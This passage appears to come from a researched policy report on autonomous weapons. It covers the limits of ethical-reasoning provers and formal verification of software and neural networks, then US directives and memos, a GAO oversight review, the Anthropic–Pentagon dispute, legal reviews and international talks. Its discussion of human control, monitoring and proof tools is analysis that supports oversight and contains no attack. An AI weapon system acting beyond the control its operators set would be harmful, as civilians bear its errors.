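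Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated the objection that their work leaves out perception. They accepted that robots' perception was far below people's, but replied that their work begins once someone has turned sensor data into formulas, and they hoped to combine it with other researchers' advances in perception. This is a fair division of labour, but it leaves the most dangerous part of the problem to others. Another objection was that people must enter all the robot's knowledge by hand. They answered that the robot could draw on large databases of facts and perhaps derive new knowledge by reasoning. That would not have helped at Minab, where the error came from the database.

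### Gaps and contradictions in the code

Bringsjord and colleagues conceded in 2006 that their method is useless if people cannot write down an ethical code for the robot. They recommended against putting robots in life-or-death situations when experts cannot express the governing principles in clear language. This limit is sensible, and it would keep robots out of much of warfare.

When a code has a gap, the robot is supposed to stop and ask a person. A hospital robot can usually reach someone, but a drone's communications may be jammed. The drone should then hold fire, which normally protects civilians. An air-defence battery, however, may let a missile hit a city if it holds fire while waiting for an answer.

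A code can also contradict itself when people break its rules. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle of this kind, which Bringsjord and colleagues told about a surgeon. A version for war has four statements:

1. The unit ought not to shell the village.
2. It ought to be that, if the unit does not shell the village, it does not tell the residents to flee.
3. If the unit shells the village, it ought to tell the residents to flee.
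4. The unit shells the village.

All four could easily be true. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that the unit ought not to tell the residents to flee, while the last two imply that it ought to. The logic does not allow both duties at once, so the four statements contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned from these statements could prove that any attack is permitted.

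Some deontic logics avoid the problem, and in 2006 the group was working to adapt them. Because rules are often broken in war, a military robot would need such a logic from the start. If all of an army's robots ran the same code, they would all have the same contradiction.

### Finding a proof in time

No program can always determine whether a statement follows from others in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some" that many provers use. A prover's search may therefore never end. Bringsjord and colleagues replied that a robot's code, background knowledge and local facts would total at most about four million formulas, that provers could already handle that many quickly enough, and that provers were getting faster.

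A later paper, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), proposes guns that lock when firing would be unethical, and reports how long the proofs took. In one simulation, the prover took less than a second on a laptop to show that a would-be mass shooter's gun must lock. In another, it took three seconds to show that police were permitted to fire at the attacker. Three seconds is acceptable for a drone that can circle, but too long for a gun that has two seconds to stop a missile. The simulations were also very simple.

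A time limit helps, since a robot that has found no proof when time runs out can hold fire. Supplying the prover with the information it needs is harder. The police simulation used the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects. Among other things, it requires that the person acting intend only the good effects and not use the bad ones as a means to them. The gun would therefore need information about the intentions of the person holding it, which no sensor measures.

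### What formal verification can establish now

Engineers can also use formal verification, which means proving things about the software itself. Until recently this was extremely laborious. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof that the code meets its specification is about 165,000 lines long. After the developers added one feature, redoing the proofs took about a person-year.

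AI has changed this quickly, and Donaldson dates the big improvement to the models of late 2025. A language model can propose a proof, and a conventional program then checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the AI coding tool Claude Code proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The researchers guided it but wrote none of the formal proof directly. The result covers programs that eventually finish, whereas a drone's control software usually runs in a loop until someone switches it off.

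Proofs that are easier to produce would help considerably with software updates, because an AI may be able to repair a proof far faster than the army could repeat the trials.

AI helps less with methods that check every state a system can be in. Twenty drones that can each be in ten states have 10²⁰ combined states. If the drones are fully interchangeable, a checker has to track only how many are in each state, which leaves about ten million cases. But if each drone communicates only with its neighbours in a ring, the number of cases falls only by a factor of about twenty. Donaldson points out that a clever language model cannot reduce the number of states.

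Neural networks, the learned programs that recognise objects in pictures, need different tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main contest, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Claude Code wrote most of the second-placed tool in two months. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

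These results are impressive, but the tools can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

The properties are also narrow. One set of problems concerns small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has only 300 artificial neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can write down exactly which advice is wrong in which situation. In most of the picture problems, the property is only that a network labels a particular image correctly and keeps that label when the pixels change slightly.

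Even this is hard to achieve. One network, trained to make its behaviour easier to prove, labelled 84% of small test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the best tool could prove that the label was right and would stay the same if each colour value changed by at most 2 on a scale of 255. A similar network labelled 57% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35% when each value could change by up to 8, which is still far less than the change mud on an ambulance would cause.

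### The specification and the sensor

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people wanted, as Donaldson stresses. If the specification of a drone's software omits the rule about ambulances, a flawless proof will show only that the drone follows the remaining rules.

AI-written proofs can make this worse, because people may also let the AI write the specification. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of whether language models can fix real software and prove the fix correct, models generated the specifications and assumptions as well as the proofs. There was too much to verify by hand, so the researchers relied on automatic checks and AI auditors. The cases they did inspect were correct. This kind of checking may be good enough for a benchmark, but an army should have people read every line of a weapon's specification, including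 lawyers who did not write it.

Nobody can write a formula that picks out every picture of an ambulance, which is why engineers train networks on examples. Without such a formula, nobody can prove that a network will recognize ambulances correctly from sensor readings. A proof can show that a network's answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be wrong, as when a network mistakes a muddy ambulance for a troop carrier.

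Proof is most useful for the parts of a weapon that do not have to recognise anything. Engineers could prove that the software cannot release more than two missiles until a person resets a counter, or that it always stops firing after ten minutes. The specification would fit on a page. The proof would still assume that the counter, clock and firing switch work, but engineers can test those thousands of times on a bench without an enemy interfering.

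## What governments require before use

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often aircraft systems may fail, and the Pentagon sets them for accidental nuclear explosions. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon instead asks senior officials to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

### The American directive of 2023

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is intended to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The department uses "minimise" to mean reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but the directive does not define an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains no thresholds itself.

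The Pentagon does not require each weapons program to state, before testing begins, the highest failure rate it will accept. Officials can therefore look at the test results first and then decide whether they are good enough. The Pentagon could have required each program to set its own limit. There are good reasons not to set one limit for every weapon, since a limit that suits a small drone would be far too loose for a bomber, and no army could run enough trials to check the strictest limits.

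The testing rules require testers to try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for instructions. Engineers must test changes made after the first round of operational testing to make sure critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests.

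The limits on time and area reduce the damage one weapon can do, and the retesting rule helps with faults introduced by updates. But the directive doesn't require testers to consider how many copies of a program an army will run at once. An official could consider fleet size when assessing the potential consequences of a failure, but doesn't have to.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels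 of human judgment over the use of force" and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

A working group supports these reviews. In a commentary on the new directive, Scharre (2023) noted that one of the group's main purposes is to advise parts of the department on whether a weapon needs approval. The table shows how the rules apply to some familiar types of weapon.

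| System | Senior approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches a wide area and attacks radars by itself | Required twice | It selects its own targets and fits no exemption |
| Sentry gun that can fire at people by itself | Required twice | The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on equipment |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while its crew can halt it | Not required | It defends a crewed ship against an urgent attack |
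| Drone that attacks a target its pilot has selected | Not required | It is semi-autonomous |
| Separate software that recommends targets | Outside the directive | It is not a weapon system |
| Program that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |

The exemption for defensive weapons makes some sense, because their crews can intervene and their targets are machines. But a Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably qualify too, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon defined these categories by a weapon's role and how it is controlled, and largely ignored how much damage it could do, though exempt weapons must still pass the tests.

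The last two rows show a bigger gap. The directive would not have governed Maven's part in the Minab strike, and it would not restrain an American program that spread the way NotPetya did.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the testing rules. Officials are also most likely to send a weapon into unfamiliar conditions in such cases.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and found that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy. It also objected that the Pentagon had replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department was only following its style guide. The verb probably matters less than the waiver and the exemptions, which let officials skip the senior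 review without breaking any rule.

### The update that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required the department to review it every year after that. No update seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

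The memorandum calls for an update that keeps pace with AI and ensures the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It does not direct the Pentagon to raise or lower the level of human judgement. It also requires AI to be reliable, meaning that it performs as required without failure under given conditions, and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Reliability concerns the likelihood of a failure and controllability helps limit its size, but the memorandum sets no numerical standard for either. Officials also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

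The memorandum's reasons are mostly about speed. President Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while rivals went ahead and used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

### Delay as a danger

In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

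The targeting doctrine of April 2026 also cites speed and rivals' progress as reasons American forces may one day need fully autonomous systems. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document, it describes an expected shift from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts them and people monitor it. In this report's terms, that is a move from semi-autonomous to supervised control, which offers much less protection when a weapon acts fast.

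The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. It suggests that AI could check target data by comparing several sources, which might have caught the old record at Minab. These measures should make some wrong strikes less likely, but the published extracts set no limit on how often strikes may go wrong or how many people one error may kill.

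A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies the same approach to counter-drone weapons and sensors. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

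Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the revised guidance, dated 5 November, directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force.

Counting delay as a risk is right in principle, because a base with no defence against drones may lose people every week that it waits. But the memo makes refusal harder than approval, even though the Pentagon's safety standard requires someone to accept the remaining risks when a system is approved. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, which exists to get these systems into use, so an official with doubts and a deadline will find it easier to approve the request.

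The rule against repeated reviews saves effort, but it relies on someone noticing when a change is material. A gun that is safe to fire at drones over an empty desert may be dangerous beside an airport. The memo mainly adds the downsides of waiting as a consideration, and it does little about the size or likelihood of a weapon's failure beyond including the question of whether the risk is manageable.

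### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced plans for a new command for autonomous weapons on 30 September. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to recommend a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

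According to National Law Review, the president can create the command without a new law, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation and its budget powers may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not include that legislation in the annual defence bill. Under the Pentagon's memo, Hegseth would get around this by delegating the powers he already has.

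The command's planners have published a rule for choosing weapons but no safety limit. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity. These are better evidence than a manufacturer's claims, but combat performance is a poor guide to rare or hidden failures. A Senate bill would give a similar command authority to run its own operational tests, so the organisation that wants the weapons would also judge whether they work.

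Rivals' progress is a stronger reason to field some autonomous weapons than others. If an enemy can launch hundreds of missiles at once, a defence that waits for a person to approve each shot may fail, and many people may die. An army that can watch a building for a week before attacking it has time to get that approval. An army that rushes unreliable weapons into use can also lose the advantage it wanted, as happened in 2003 when Patriot batteries lost their authority to fire.

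### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and software agents. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher.

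All ten Pentagon AI projects reviewed by the GAO had taken at least one step towards oversight, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). But four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. Officials had identified risks in operational use for six projects but not for the other four, which may be harmless or may not have been examined closely enough.

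The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because a fault that testing missed may appear only after an army has many copies in use. The 2023 directive requires this monitoring for weapons, but not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage. The responsible-AI principles are weaker than the directive, since they came from a memo and were not a formal instruction, as GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR.

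GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, three "don't know" answers in ten would be compatible with a true department-wide share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The auditors asked whether safeguards existed, but did not measure how often the systems fail or how much harm they could do.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Government Accountability Office recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations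 but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces have used them in operations against Iran. According to Bloomberg, the company fell out with the Pentagon by insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force.

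The Pentagon has mostly addressed who gets to decide how AI is used, rather than what to require before use. Its January 2026 strategy calls for AI models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses, according to GAO. The June memorandum goes further and tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. In an article assessing the memorandum, Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describe this rule as widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, which was still going on in June.

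The Pentagon and the company may not currently disagree much about reliability. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, the company's condition rules out little that the Pentagon is doing now, but it would matter a great deal if the future described in the April doctrine arrives.

Jensen and colleagues found that language models gave inconsistent advice on escalation, which lends some independent support to Amodei's caution. But their study tested advice rather than target recognition, and it does not apply to a gun like Phalanx, which can shoot down a missile without a language model. Anthropic's argument is about the likelihood of failure, but Bloomberg's account does not give a failure rate that would satisfy the company.

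The June memorandum also bars suppliers from being able to disable or materially change military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule should prevent a company from sending every drone a bad update on its own, as CrowdStrike did with its customers' computers. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault may have to persuade an official before anyone switches the system off.

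### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires a legal review before one is bought or modified, and senior officials check that the review is complete before the weapon enters service.

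The law prohibits weapons that an army cannot aim at a military target, so lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon need to know how often it attacks the wrong thing. However, Article 36 sets no acceptable failure rate and no limit on the size of a failure. Reviewers could approve a program that wrongly attacks one target in 10,000 without asking whether the army will run it in ten drones or ten thousand.

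Learned software makes such reviews harder because a lawyer cannot judge it from a description of how the weapon is supposed to work. The lawyer needs results from tests in conditions like those in which the army will use the weapon, and new results after an important update. Ten days may be enough to review a radio jammer with well-known effects, but for a gun that has learned to recognise its targets, most of the work is gathering the information needed before the ten days can begin.

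### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed creating one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them.

At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to spend two years working out an instrument. Anews reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. *Banner Brief*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that summarised reports by Reuters, the Guardian and Newsweek, says the conference's chair proposed a mandate to "negotiate" the instrument, but the agreed text says "elaborate" because some countries rejected "negotiate".

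About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The Afghan news agency Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States had suggested five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. Diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates did look for a compromise, but that Russia deliberately used up time with procedural objections that led to the cancellation of some sessions. The Guardian counted France and Germany among the countries that preferred non-binding rules, while NPR counted them among those that wanted a strict timetable for binding ones.

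The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses the likelihood of failure, although someone would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be. The ban on targeting people removes one of the most hazardous tasks, which should reduce the harm from many failures, but a weapon could still mistake a city bus for a missile launcher. Restrictions on the remaining weapons could limit the harm from such mistakes if they capped the number of attacks or the time a weapon may operate alone.

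The November mandate only arranges further work, so it does not address the size or likelihood of a failure. Even a good treaty in 2028 would come after the planned start of the American command and about two years after Russian drones began selecting targets over Zaporizhzhia.

### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that no major military operation may go ahead on an AI system's decision alone. China's foreign ministry, as reported in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention specific limits on military systems.

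Neither government has published rules or a way to check compliance. The understanding is broader but vaguer than the one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Requiring a human decision may make some errors less likely, depending on what the person can see and how long they have to decide, but the understanding sets no limit on the harm from errors that still occur. Bessent did not say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval is enough, a commander could comply by signing a list of 1,000 targets without examining any of them.
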